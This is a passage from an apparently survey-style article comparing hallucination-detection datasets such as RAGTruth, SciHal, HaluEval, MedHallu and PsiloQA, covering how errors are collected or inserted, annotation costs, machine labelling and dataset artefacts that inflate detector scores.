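| TRIVIA+, by Chen and colleagues | Two to six people from a pool of 18 fluent in English | Two rounds, with feedback from the researchers | More votes, then the majority | 3,224 answers with human labels, plus noisy training labels |
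| HalluMatData, by Vangala and colleagues | None reported | None | None | 3,269 answers with automatic scores |

These datasets also differ in what counts as an error. Bekhouche and colleagues' specialists judged whether answers were factually correct, while the annotators for SciHal, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ judged whether the source text supported them. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators should accept even a clearly wrong statement if the article supports it.

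RAGTruth has the most straightforward form of double annotation: two people independently marked every answer, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 91.8% of answers, and their agreement on spans was 78.8%. Each annotator saw the evidence on one page with six different models' answers to the same question, so they had to read the passages only once. The corpus has 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers. It is now dated, since all six models are from 2023, but researchers still rely on it. *LUMINA* (2025), which presents another detector, used both RAGTruth and a later extension with answers from Llama-3-8B. RAGTruth also supplies about 41% of the items in the benchmark by Huang and Lane, which merges six datasets, none of them devoted to a specialised science.

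In SciHal, a language model did part of the work of a second annotator. A specialist labelled each claim and wrote one to three sentences of justification. If the model chose the same label, that label was final. If not, which happened for about half of the claims, a second specialist labelled the claim and a third made the final decision after reading both sets of reasons. This saves a lot of specialist time, but nobody checks a mistake that the first specialist and the model share.

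Li and colleagues drew the validation and test sets entirely from the disputed claims, so these sets have the most carefully reviewed labels and the hardest claims. Two specialists gave the same label to only 55% of the disputed claims.

Chen and colleagues' annotators were not specialists, although the paper calls its labels expert annotations. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and a pair who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first round of annotation, each answer therefore started with two annotators and went to four or six if they disagreed. The researchers then removed the weakest annotators, and three people labelled each of the remaining answers. The guidelines include a difficulty rating for texts with several words that the annotator still doesn't understand after looking them up. An annotator in that position can perhaps match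 phrases between an answer and an article, but could not judge whether an unfamiliar paraphrase in organic chemistry keeps the original meaning.

HalluMatData contains natural model answers but no human labels. Vangala and colleagues took questions from the materials science literature, had LLaMA-2 models answer them, and collected reference answers from journals and databases. A program graded each answer, largely by its similarity to the reference answer and by consistency checks. It placed about 72% of the answers in the "high hallucination" category and 57 answers in the lowest one.

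Similarity to a correct answer is a poor guide to whether a scientific statement is true. The altered ice answer would look very similar to the correct one because only one verb differs, while a correct answer with another emphasis could look quite different. Vangala and colleagues recognise this difficulty, saying that an answer about making high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in comparable amounts, needs to be judged on its thermodynamics and synthesis methods. Their detector's reported accuracy of 82% was measured against the automatic grades, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector finds real mistakes.

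### Questions that researchers asked

The errors in HalluTruthQA-4K are natural, but specialists wrote the questions for the dataset. SciHal comes closer to real use. Li and colleagues started with more than 50,000 questions that people had put to Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant, and kept complete English questions in five areas: engineering, environmental science, medicine, agricultural and biological sciences, and computer science. GPT-4o reworded the questions to protect users' privacy, and 488 remained in the final release. Scopus AI answered each one using up to 20 abstracts as evidence, and the researchers extracted 4,592 claims from the answers.

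The labels have two levels. The upper level records whether the abstracts entail a claim, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. The lower level divides unverifiable claims by whether the abstracts are on the same topic as the claim, and contradictions into five types: wrong name, wrong number, reversal, missing information and misinterpretation. Entailment is not divided, so there are eight labels in total.

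Missing information and misinterpretation matter a lot in science. Li and colleagues give the example of an abstract which reports that exercise improves health when combined with a balanced diet. A claim that drops the condition misrepresents the finding but contains no wrong words to mark. SciHal avoids this problem by labelling whole claims instead of spans. A span-level test would need a rule for omissions, such as marking the sentence where the condition belongs.

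To design these types, Li and colleagues looked at 136 pieces of user feedback. About 35% of the complaints were that the answer missed the main concept, 21% that it was factually wrong, 21% that it was too general, and 12% that its references were unrelated. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to comment. Still, it suggests that even a perfect test set of false statements would cover only some of the problems researchers complain about.

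SciHal is also only partly natural. To get enough examples of each type, the researchers used a language model to alter 65% of the claims before the specialists saw them.

### Results from the competitions

Thirteen teams entered *HalluScoring 2026*, the competition that used HalluTruthQA-4K. In the part based entirely on that dataset, half of the score was the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean answers. The other half was the share of items on which the system both got the verdict right and chose the correct answer from the six candidates.

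| Subject | Best score, candidates visible during detection | Best score, candidates hidden during detection | Organisers' baseline, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| General knowledge, including science | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

In the baseline, Fanar judged its own answers. The same team won in both subjects with a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model trained to pick the true candidate and, separately, the candidate closest to the answer being judged. If the two picks differed, the system labelled the answer as hallucinated. According to *Halluscoring 2026*, teams could use only openly available models of up to 13 billion parameters, and their systems could not search for information. The scores therefore don't measure what the strongest current models could do.

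Another part of the competition shows that a detector can transfer poorly from one natural collection to another. Teams trained their detectors on a mixture of HalluTruthQA-4K and HalluScore, a second Arabic dataset, but the final test used HalluScore alone. The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The winning system for new questions scored 0.94 on the mixed development set and 0.77 on the final test. The organisers attribute the drop partly to HalluScore's unusually difficult questions. Training on natural errors evidently did not prepare the detectors for natural errors of a different kind.

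In SciHal, the best of 11 teams scored a weighted F1 of 0.62 with three labels, and the best result with eight labels was 0.47. These scores are for the claims on which a specialist and a language model had disagreed, so they probably understate how well the systems would do on an ordinary sample. But Li and colleagues split the data by claim, so every question in the test set also appears in the training set. They acknowledge that this may have helped systems that memorise.

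### What annotation costs

Few projects publish their annotation costs, and neither Bekhouche and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues state theirs. SciHal's claims took an average of seven minutes each to annotate, or about 540 hours in total. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid their graduates, this would be roughly $13,000, and specialists in medicine or engineering probably charge much more.

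Each natural error takes more annotation time to find as models improve. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 made errors in only 48 of its 989 answers to questions. At that rate, annotators would need to read about 10,300 GPT-4 answers to find 500 with hallucinations. Even at seven minutes an answer, this would take some 1,200 hours, nearly all of them spent checking answers that contain no errors. Inserting an error, by contrast, takes about two attempts, however accurate the original answers are. Builders who prefer natural errors therefore usually look for ways to find more of them before the annotators start.

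### Making a natural collection balanced

The simplest way to get many errors is to choose a weak model and hard questions. This probably explains why HalluTruthQA-4K was nearly balanced between clean answers and answers with errors without any filtering. Discarding 422 of its 2,211 clean answers would make the two groups equal.

Chen and colleagues had a large commercial model answer questions from five existing datasets that supply reference answers. They measured the word overlap between each answer and its reference answer with a standard score called ROUGE, and kept only the questions that scored below 0.1. Two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions. The answers remain natural because this filtering selects them without changing them.

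Of the 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+, 1,123 (35%) were hallucinated. Chen and colleagues give no rate for unfiltered answers, so the size of the increase from filtering is unknown. The filter was rough, because an answer can share few words with the reference just by being longer or phrased differently. Although the filter had picked answers that looked wrong, only 18% of the large model's were hallucinated, compared with 41% of Gemma's and 43% of Mixtral's.

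The filter also removes the errors that matter most in a science test. If the reference answer is "water expands when it freezes" and the model writes "water contracts when it freezes", four of the five words match and the filter drops the question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too few subtle errors like this. In their defence, they report that detectors do about equally well on answers with almost no overlap and answers with slightly more. But both groups are below the 0.1 limit, so the comparison doesn't show how well detectors do on the answers the filter excluded.

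The sample is uneven across subjects too. Questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that often requires arithmetic, make up 42% of TRIVIA+ and about 60% of its hallucinated answers. The only medical questions, which are about COVID-19, contribute 139 answers. About 20 of these are hallucinated, which is too few to measure how well a detector works on medical text.

Another option is to select questions instead of answers. HalluScore kept 827 questions that consistently caused models to hallucinate and collected answers from 17 models. This produces plenty of errors, but the test consists of trick questions, and a detector's score on them may not apply to the ordinary questions users ask.

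A builder can also annotate everything and discard clean answers until the numbers match. RAGTruth shows what this does to a sample. Each of its six models answered the same 989 questions:

| Model | Hallucinated answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 320 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 378 | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B | 399 | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 510 | 52% |

About 4,200 of the answers are clean, and a builder would have to discard nearly 2,500 of them. If the builder picks these at random, the two OpenAI models will have written 44% of the remaining clean answers but only 7% of the hallucinated ones. A program that recognised OpenAI's style and labelled those answers clean and all the others hallucinated would be right about 69% of the time without checking any facts.

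The remedy is to keep as many clean answers as hallucinated ones from each model. This would leave about 3,400 items, but only 96 would come from GPT-4, so the test would mainly measure how well detectors find the errors of weaker models. RAGTruth has six answers to each question, so a builder could also pair a hallucinated answer with a clean one to the same question, which controls for topic as inserted pairs do.

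Length needs the same attention. In HalluTruthQA-4K, hallucinated answers average 36 words and clean ones average 27, and longer questions lead to errors more often. If a builder balanced this dataset by discarding clean items at random, a program that flagged every question longer than ten words would be right about 57% of the time.

Li and colleagues' solution was to have a model alter 65% of the claims. This gives better control over error types but brings back the doubts about inserted errors. The released data have no field marking which claims the model altered, so researchers cannot easily score detectors on the unaltered claims alone. If the full answers still contain the original wording, a detector could also spot an altered claim by comparing it with the answer, which would be an artefact of how the dataset was built.

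A balanced set can be poor training data. Huang and Lane found that detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of the data they learned from. A detector trained on examples that were 96% hallucinated flagged far too much when errors were rare, while one trained on RAGTruth's mostly clean summaries missed errors in datasets that had more of them. They advise builders to include enough examples of rare errors but to keep, or explicitly model, the error rate expected in use. Builders should therefore publish the balanced test together with the clean answers they left out of it, because without those answers nobody can work out how often the models were wrong.

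## The case for letting models provoke and label errors

Specialists could need about 1,200 hours to find 500 natural errors by GPT-4, and they would spend most of that time on answers with nothing wrong. Some builders therefore put one model in a position where it is likely to fail, have another model mark its mistakes, and ask people to check only a sample of the marks.

Supporters say this approach keeps the main advantage of natural errors at much lower cost. The errors are genuine, because nobody edits the answers or tells the model to say anything false. The builder can also produce plenty of them by making the task harder.

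### Questions with the evidence withheld

Rykov and colleagues built the PsiloQA dataset this way, starting with random Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote three questions of varying difficulty about each passage, with reference answers. For a passage about ice, it might write the question "How much does water expand when it freezes?" and the answer "about 9%".

Next, 24 models answered the questions without the passages. A model that can read the passage only has to copy the 9%, but one that relies on memory might answer 4%.

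GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer. It copied out the answer with tags around any words that disagreed, here "4%", or left it unchanged if it found no discrepancy. The prompt instructed it to mark words precisely and discouraged tagging the whole answer.

Two sets of filters then removed a total of 6,575 items. A program dropped items with unpaired tags, empty spans, or answers that GPT-4o had altered while copying them. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, picked out opinion questions, questions that made no sense without the passage, and answers in which a model had declined to respond.

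In this design, GPT-4o has an advantage over the models it marks because it is given the passage. It only has to compare texts, so it needs no more knowledge of ice than they have. However, it may tag a true detail as an error if the passage omits it.

The finished dataset has 63,792 training items, 3,355 validation items and 2,897 test items. About 14,000 answers are clean, enough for a balanced set of 28,000. But they make up only a fifth of the total, so a detector trained on all the data may flag too much. Geography and sport each account for 25–30% of the items. Anyone building a chemistry test would have to repeat the procedure with chemistry texts, and Rykov and colleagues give no evidence of how well GPT-4o would label errors in that field.

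### Cost and agreement with people

Labelling PsiloQA with GPT-4o cost about $535, or less than a cent per item. Rykov and colleagues roughly estimate that human labelling of RAGTruth's question-answering part cost $3,000, or about 51 cents for each of its 5,934 items. They also describe PsiloQA as more than 17 times cheaper. But the totals differ by a factor of 5.6 and the costs per item by a factor of 66, so they may be referring only to the English third of PsiloQA, whose share of the cost would be about $176.

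To check the labels, three annotators with master's degrees marked 100 English test items. The overlap between two annotators' marks, calculated as for ReFACT, averaged 77%. GPT-4o's overlap with the annotators' combined marks was 71%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the combined marks include every character that any annotator marked, but they suggest that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators nearly as much as they agreed with each other. Nobody made the same check in the other 13 languages.

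### Asking for more detail than a model knows

Builders can also provoke errors by asking for many specific details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used about 24,000 prompts on subjects such as viral DNA replication, court cases and research literature. Each ended by asking for as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible.

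No passage came with these questions, so the labeller had to find its own evidence. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two groups as hallucinated. Counting unverifiable entities this way is risky in a specialised science, where the evidence for a correct value may be in a paper that a web search does not find.

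Claude sometimes invented text that was not in the answer it was checking. In one case it flagged a sum that Accel Partners had invested in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues therefore discarded every span that did not match the answer word for word.

They tested the remaining labels in two ways. First, a person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The sample was small, so the true agreement rate could be from about 72% to 92%. Second, a model reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in 100 texts. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

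Claude gave the right verdict on every planted error it picked out for checking. It missed the other 175 because it never picked them out, so a builder could perhaps reduce the misses by listing every checkable detail first. Obeso and colleagues warn that the results may overstate how well the method works, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what models write unprompted.

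These error rates help explain why builders provoke errors before using a machine labeller. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are wrong. At the measured rates, Claude would flag 81 of them along with 142 correct ones, so most of its flags would be mistaken. If 400 were wrong, it would flag 322 of them and 95 correct ones, so 77% of its flags would be right.

The method can also miss errors in how real things relate to each other. For example, the statement that mitochondria produce glucose is false but contains no invented entity. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues had not designed the procedure for them. They also told Claude to overlook small technicalities and look for things the model had plainly made up. Anyone building a test for a technical field would have to reverse that instruction.

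### Auditing a machine judge in medicine

Labels in a specialised field need an audit by experts. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) had BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answer 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. They chose it partly because it was prone to hallucinate. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer that clinicians had verified, and judged 348 answers (36%) to be wrong. It judged each answer as a whole and marked no spans.

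Three medical students then judged 100 of the answers, with the same information as GPT-4o. The paper calls this combination of one model and a group of people a "dual-judge" system. GPT-4o matched the students' majority vote 94% of the time. The individual students matched it 89%, 87% and 80% of the time, even though their own votes counted towards it.

Liao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable main judge, but the audit is weaker than the 94% suggests. The students agreed with each other only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.287), mainly because one of them, a first-year student, was much stricter, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard. By that vote, only 13 of the 100 answers were wrong, so a judge that passed everything would have scored 87%. GPT-4o caught 11 of the 13. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sample,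 in which GPT-4o had judged 37 of the answers to be wrong.

An audit also lets a builder correct the totals. Liao and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes and *f* is the share of wrong answers it passes. In the audit, *t* = 83/87 = 0.954 and *f* = 2/13 = 0.154. GPT-4o passed 63.8% of BioMistral's answers, so the corrected accuracy is (0.638 − 0.154) / 0.800, or about 60.5%.

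With only 13 wrong answers, *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%, which would put the corrected accuracy anywhere from 66% down to 37%. An auditor should therefore include many more answers that are likely to be wrong. The formula also can't identify which labels are mistaken, so it can correct an overall error rate but not individual test items.

Human agreement was stronger in another medical audit. For *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for models that read medical images as well as text, two evaluators with medical backgrounds checked a 10% sample. They agreed with each other 96.2% of the time, and with the machine judge 94.0% of the time, on whether an answer was correct. They agreed with the judge 90–92% of the time on which stage of the model's reasoning contained a hallucination.

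### Mistakes with a pattern

Critics object that a machine labeller's mistakes are systematic and cluster on hard cases. If GPT-4o misunderstands a point of thermodynamics, it may mislabel every item that depends on it. A random sample is mostly easier items, so an audit of that sample can show high agreement even when the labels that matter most are wrong.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found this pattern in model judges, which can agree well with people overall but struggle on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A correct reference answer written by a person helps a lot. With better references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. PsiloQA only partly avoids this problem, because GPT-4o could see the passage but had written the reference answers itself.

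Whether a model flags too much or too little depends on the task. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B marked unsupported spans in answers to RAGTruth's prompts. It mostly flagged too much and seldom missed a clear error. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studied a related task, marking the names of things in a text. On a biomedical collection, most of the models' errors were missed names. A test builder therefore can't assume that a model that flags too much in everyday text will also do so in biochemistry.

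Rykov and colleagues suggest combining labels from several strong models to reduce the bias of any one. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. In *MedHal-Loc*, an expert rejected nearly all the spans on which three models had largely agreed. The detectors trained by Obeso and colleagues scored about the same when Claude Opus 4, another Anthropic model, supplied the test labels, but this is only mildly reassuring because the two labelling models may share errors.

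### What bad labels do to a trained detector

Systematic mistakes could be worse for training than random ones, because a detector can learn their pattern. In an earlier study of text classification, which Chen and colleagues cite, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that a language model performed well despite random noise but poorly with the mistakes of automatic labelling.

Chen and colleagues tested this for hallucination detection. They trained Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ with five sets of labels and scored each version against the same human-verified labels. One set came from an AI judge. Two imitated human mistakes: one used the labels of annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, and the other substituted individual dissenting votes. Another set had labels flipped at random.

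| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | Taken as correct | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| AI judge | About 25% | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting votes | 15% | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 0.732 |

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues say that systematic noise, as opposed to random noise, significantly hinders detection. Their results do not support this. Measured by F1, random flips did as much harm as any other noise, and the AI judge's labels did the least, even though more of them were wrong. Only accuracy fits the claim, since it fell by three or four points with systematic noise and not at all with random flips. But they set each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, which makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. In their discussion, they report no significant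 difference between the two kinds of noise.

The same experiment shows the risk of bad test labels much more clearly. The AI judge's labels inflated the score of the language model shown three examples and widened its lead over the fine-tuned Mistral from 0.03 to 0.22 in F1. Randomly flipping labels lowered both models' scores, to about 0.61 and 0.62. A test with machine labels therefore favours detectors that resemble the labeller, while random mistakes mostly make every detector look worse.

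### Machine labels for training, expert labels for testing

Defenders of machine labelling can accept this warning and still train on the data, using a smaller set labelled by experts for the test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction for items with no stable best answer. They may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items because each label is treated as the truth.

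The best evidence for this position comes from Rykov and colleagues, who trained the same small detector on either the English part of PsiloQA or the human-labelled questions in RAGTruth. On English items from Mu-SHROOM, a separate human-labelled test, the detector's marks had a 59% overlap with the human marks after training on PsiloQA and 40% after training on RAGTruth. Training on both gave 56%.

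The comparison shows that a large set of machine labels can be more useful for training than a small set of careful human ones. It doesn't show that machine labels are better, because PsiloQA's English part is several times larger and its answers come from models that also supplied answers for Mu-SHROOM. On two other tests, the overlap was about the same whichever dataset the detector was trained on.

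Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of Claude's labels and trivia questions with known answers, then tested them on mathematics problems, a subject Claude had not labelled. The best detector for Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong solution a higher score than a correct one 87.5% of the time. The detectors had evidently learned something about correctness beyond Claude's labelling habits.

This division of labour is also practical for specialists. At SciHal's rate of seven minutes per claim, labelling PsiloQA's training items would take about 7,400 hours, while labelling a test of 1,000 items would take 117. PsiloQA, however, used GPT-4o to label its test items too, and people checked only 100 of them, so a detector's score on PsiloQA partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

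## Do inserted errors resemble the errors models make?

The most striking evidence that inserted errors do not resemble the errors models make comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained the same small model, Mistral-7B, to detect hallucinated answers in three datasets. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT was asked to write the false answers, the detector had an F1 of 99.6%. On natural errors, its F1 was 67.1% in RAGTruth and 66.3% in TRIVIA+. (A caption in the paper gives the range as 66–69%, but the 69% belongs to a different detector.) They conclude that errors written on request may look natural to a person but are easier for a program to detect, so a high score on them can be misleading.

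### How ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and a passage of relevant facts, and told it to write a plausible but false answer. The instructions described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and reasoning badly from the passage. One example for ChatGPT to imitate changed "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70".

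ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one after reading all the instructions at once and one after going through them in a conversation. It then picked the more plausible one. No human checked that the chosen answer was false.

However, ChatGPT wrote only the false answers, and the true ones came from HotpotQA, so a detector could do well just by recognising ChatGPT's phrasing. The prompt also allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the true one, which is a large difference when the true answer is a single word such as "Conservative".

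HaluEval was hard for models without special training. ChatGPT judged 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly and Claude 2 69.8%. Li, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the false answers were hard to detect because they closely resembled the true ones. They also collected 5,000 natural ChatGPT answers, of which human annotators judged 977 to contain hallucinations. ChatGPT classified 79.4% of the 5,000 correctly, but labelling every answer as free of hallucinations would have scored 80.5%, and none of the 11 models tested beat that. ChatGPT's higher score on the natural answers is therefore no evidence that natural errors were easier to find.

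### What the comparison of detectors shows

F1 is a poor measure for comparing the three datasets because they contain different shares of hallucinated answers. The share is 50% in HaluEval, about 35% in TRIVIA+ and, as inferred from the published scores, about 18% in the RAGTruth test questions. A program that flagged every answer as hallucinated would have an F1 of 0.67, 0.52 and 0.31 respectively.

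A fairer measure is the average of two shares: the hallucinated answers that a detector flags and the clean answers that it passes. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure whatever the mix. The following values come from the precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues published:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on each dataset | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
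| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to judge | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Claude, which had instructions but no training examples, did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Inserted errors were much easier only for Mistral, which had trained on thousands of similar ones. This suggests that Mistral learned how ChatGPT writes false answers rather than how to check facts. SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers to a question and looks for disagreement with the one being tested, did far worse on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but only somewhat worse on TRIVIA+. Its results therefore don't show a clear split between inserted and natural errors.

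Other differences between the datasets could explain part of Mistral's result. Mistral had many more examples to learn from in HaluEval, which has 20,000 items, than in TRIVIA+, which has 3,224. The median evidence passage has 321 characters in HaluEval, about 1,200 in RAGTruth and about 2,800 in TRIVIA+. Mistral's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.73 with passages under 1,000 characters and 0.50 with those over 5,000, so length matters, but even the score on shorter passages is far below 99.6%. The questions, the answer lengths and the models that wrote the answers differ too. Training a detector on one dataset and scoring it on another would be a more direct test, which Chen and colleagues leave for future work.

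They also mapped each dataset. A language model turned every item into a long list of numbers, and a program called UMAP reduced each list to two coordinates, placing similar items close together. HaluEval's hallucinated items are separate from its clean ones on the map, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are mixed in with the clean items. Some feature of the text separates HaluEval's two groups, but the map doesn't show which one. It could be length, phrasing, or a conflict between the answer and the evidence, since the model that produced the numbers was trained to recognise contradictions.

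### Clues that give the label away

Length is the easiest clue to measure. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial documents. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A program that passed every answer under 28 words and flagged the rest would be right at least 75% of the time. A program that looked only for numbers would do little better than chance, because 71% of the hallucinated answers and 67% of the faithful ones contained a number.

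However, a difference in length isn't always an artefact, because a longer answer usually makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied what AI models wrote about chest X-rays and found that length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.78. For narrow questions with short answers, the AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length often worked as well as more elaborate detectors, and that hallucinated answers were longer both in HaluEval and in natural model output.

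A builder who makes all the answers equally long may therefore remove a clue that detectors could use in practice. A better check is to score a program that uses only answer length on both the test and a sample of natural answers from the same field. If length predicts the label much better in the test than in the natural answers, the way the test was built is probably responsible.

Style is harder to measure because it can involve any habit of wording. The usual check is to train a simple classifier on the answers, without the questions or evidence, and test it on answers to questions it has not seen. If it clearly beats chance, some feature of the wording predicts the label. For a science test, the classifier should be too simple to contain any scientific knowledge, perhaps one that only counts words and pairs of words. A large model might succeed by using facts from its training, such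 as that water expands on freezing, rather than an artefact in the wording. Running this check on HaluEval would show how much of Mistral's 99.6% depends on wording alone.

An inserted error can also contradict the rest of the answer. Suppose the second sentence of the ice answer were "This expansion can also burst pipes." If a builder changes "expands" to "contracts" in the first sentence and leaves the second unchanged, a reader can find the error without knowing any physics. Negated sentences are especially prone to this because later sentences often assume the original statement. ReFACT instructed its editing model to avoid such contradictions, but the model may not always have followed that instruction.

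To check whether inserted errors make answers contradict themselves, a builder can ask a model whether any two statements in an answer conflict, and tell it not to judge whether either is true. If the model finds conflicts in many altered answers but few clean ones, the test partly measures the ability to spot contradictions. Models also contradict themselves in normal use, so this check requires a sample of natural errors for comparison.

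### MedHallu and the missing studies

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote false answers to 10,000 medical research questions from PubMedQA, a dataset built from the abstracts of medical papers. Each question is based on a paper's title, the true answer is the abstract's conclusion, and the evidence is the rest of the abstract.

Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, received all three and wrote a wrong answer that resembled the true one. The error could be a misinterpreted question, missing essential information, a false biological mechanism or invented evidence. Pandit and colleagues kept each false answer within 10% of the true one's length, so length is little help in telling them apart.

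They then graded the false answers by difficulty, by showing three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) the true and false answers without the evidence and asking each to choose the more accurate one. A false answer was hard if all three models chose it, medium if two did, and easy if only one did. The paper gives two different rules for how many models had to choose a false answer. In one place it requires a majority and in another only one, and only the second rule allows for an easy category.

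Another program checked that the false answer differed in meaning from the true one. If an answer failed either check, the researchers had a model rewrite it using written feedback, with up to five attempts in all. If every attempt failed, they kept the false answer most similar to the true one, so some of the answers they kept as false may be true.

Pandit and colleagues tested 14 models, all from early 2025 or before. The table gives their F1 scores:

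| Detector | All items, no evidence | Hard items, no evidence | All items, with evidence | Hard items, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Average of nine other general models | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Average of four medical models | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

On the hard items without evidence, no model beat the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging everything. But these items were chosen because they had fooled the three models that graded them. Those models were also among the 14 detectors, and they scored only 0.35 to 0.45. The low scores show that a builder can find errors that fool particular models, but they don't measure how often those models would miss the errors in ordinary medical answers.

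The mix of errors is also unusual, with misinterpretations of the question making up 76% of the false answers and invented evidence only 0.5%. Pandit and colleagues illustrate misinterpretation with a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis. The "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but irrelevant. A detector that looks for false statements would correctly find none, but would be marked wrong. In HalluTruthQA-4K's science answers, by contrast, nearly all the marked errors contradicted a known fact.

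*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious artefact. Three models judged whether the true answers in the 1,000 items based on PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions made sense without the abstract. By majority vote, 510 did not, usually because they referred to the study itself. One question is whether mitochondria play a role in reshaping the leaves of the lace plant. The true answer mentions "our findings" and calls the work the first report of its kind, while the false answer describes only a mechanism involving calcium channels and enzymes.

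Only 71 of the 1,000 false answers referred to a study in this way. By Farrow and colleagues' counts, a program with no medical knowledge could pass every answer that does so, flag all the others, and be right about 72% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.77, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.74 on the full dataset without evidence. Farrow and colleagues removed the 510 items before using the dataset in their own work.

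The untrained models that graded the difficulty don't seem to have used this clue. About 42% of the 510 affected items were hard, compared with 40% of the other 490. If references to a study had helped the models pick the true answer, a smaller share of the affected items should have fooled all three. This matches the pattern in HaluEval, where the model trained on the dataset had the large advantage. An artefact that does little harm to a test of general models may therefore still make the test useless for trained detectors.

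Farrow and colleagues also tried a model that judges only whether one text follows from another, giving it the abstract and each answer but no grading criteria. On the hard items, it separated true from false answers about as well as detailed checklists of medical facts did. The true answer comes from the same paper as the abstract, so comparing the two is often enough to identify it. This is reasonable when testing whether evidence supports an answer, but a detector's score when it is given the evidence is a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

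### Training on inserted errors and testing on natural ones

This problem predates chatbots. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that the simple synthetic errors then common in training data did not reflect the mistakes in machine-written summaries of BBC articles, and that human-labelled errors were better training data. Zhou and colleagues' detector, trained on automatically replaced words, beat the flag-everything baseline on translations but not on one system's BBC summaries.

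FAVA is a more recent detector, built on Llama-2-7B and trained on synthetic data. Huang and Lane tested it on FavaBench, a dataset from the same project, and were surprised by its span F1 of only 0.235. This looks like a clear failure to transfer from inserted errors to natural ones, but other detectors in their benchmark had the same difficulty:

| Test data | FAVA, trained on synthetic errors | LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | RAGTruth's own detector | GPT-5-mini, instructed to judge |
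|---|---|---|---|---|
| FavaBench | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Mu-SHROOM, English questions | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| FaithBench, summaries by recent models | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| BBC summaries by older systems | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

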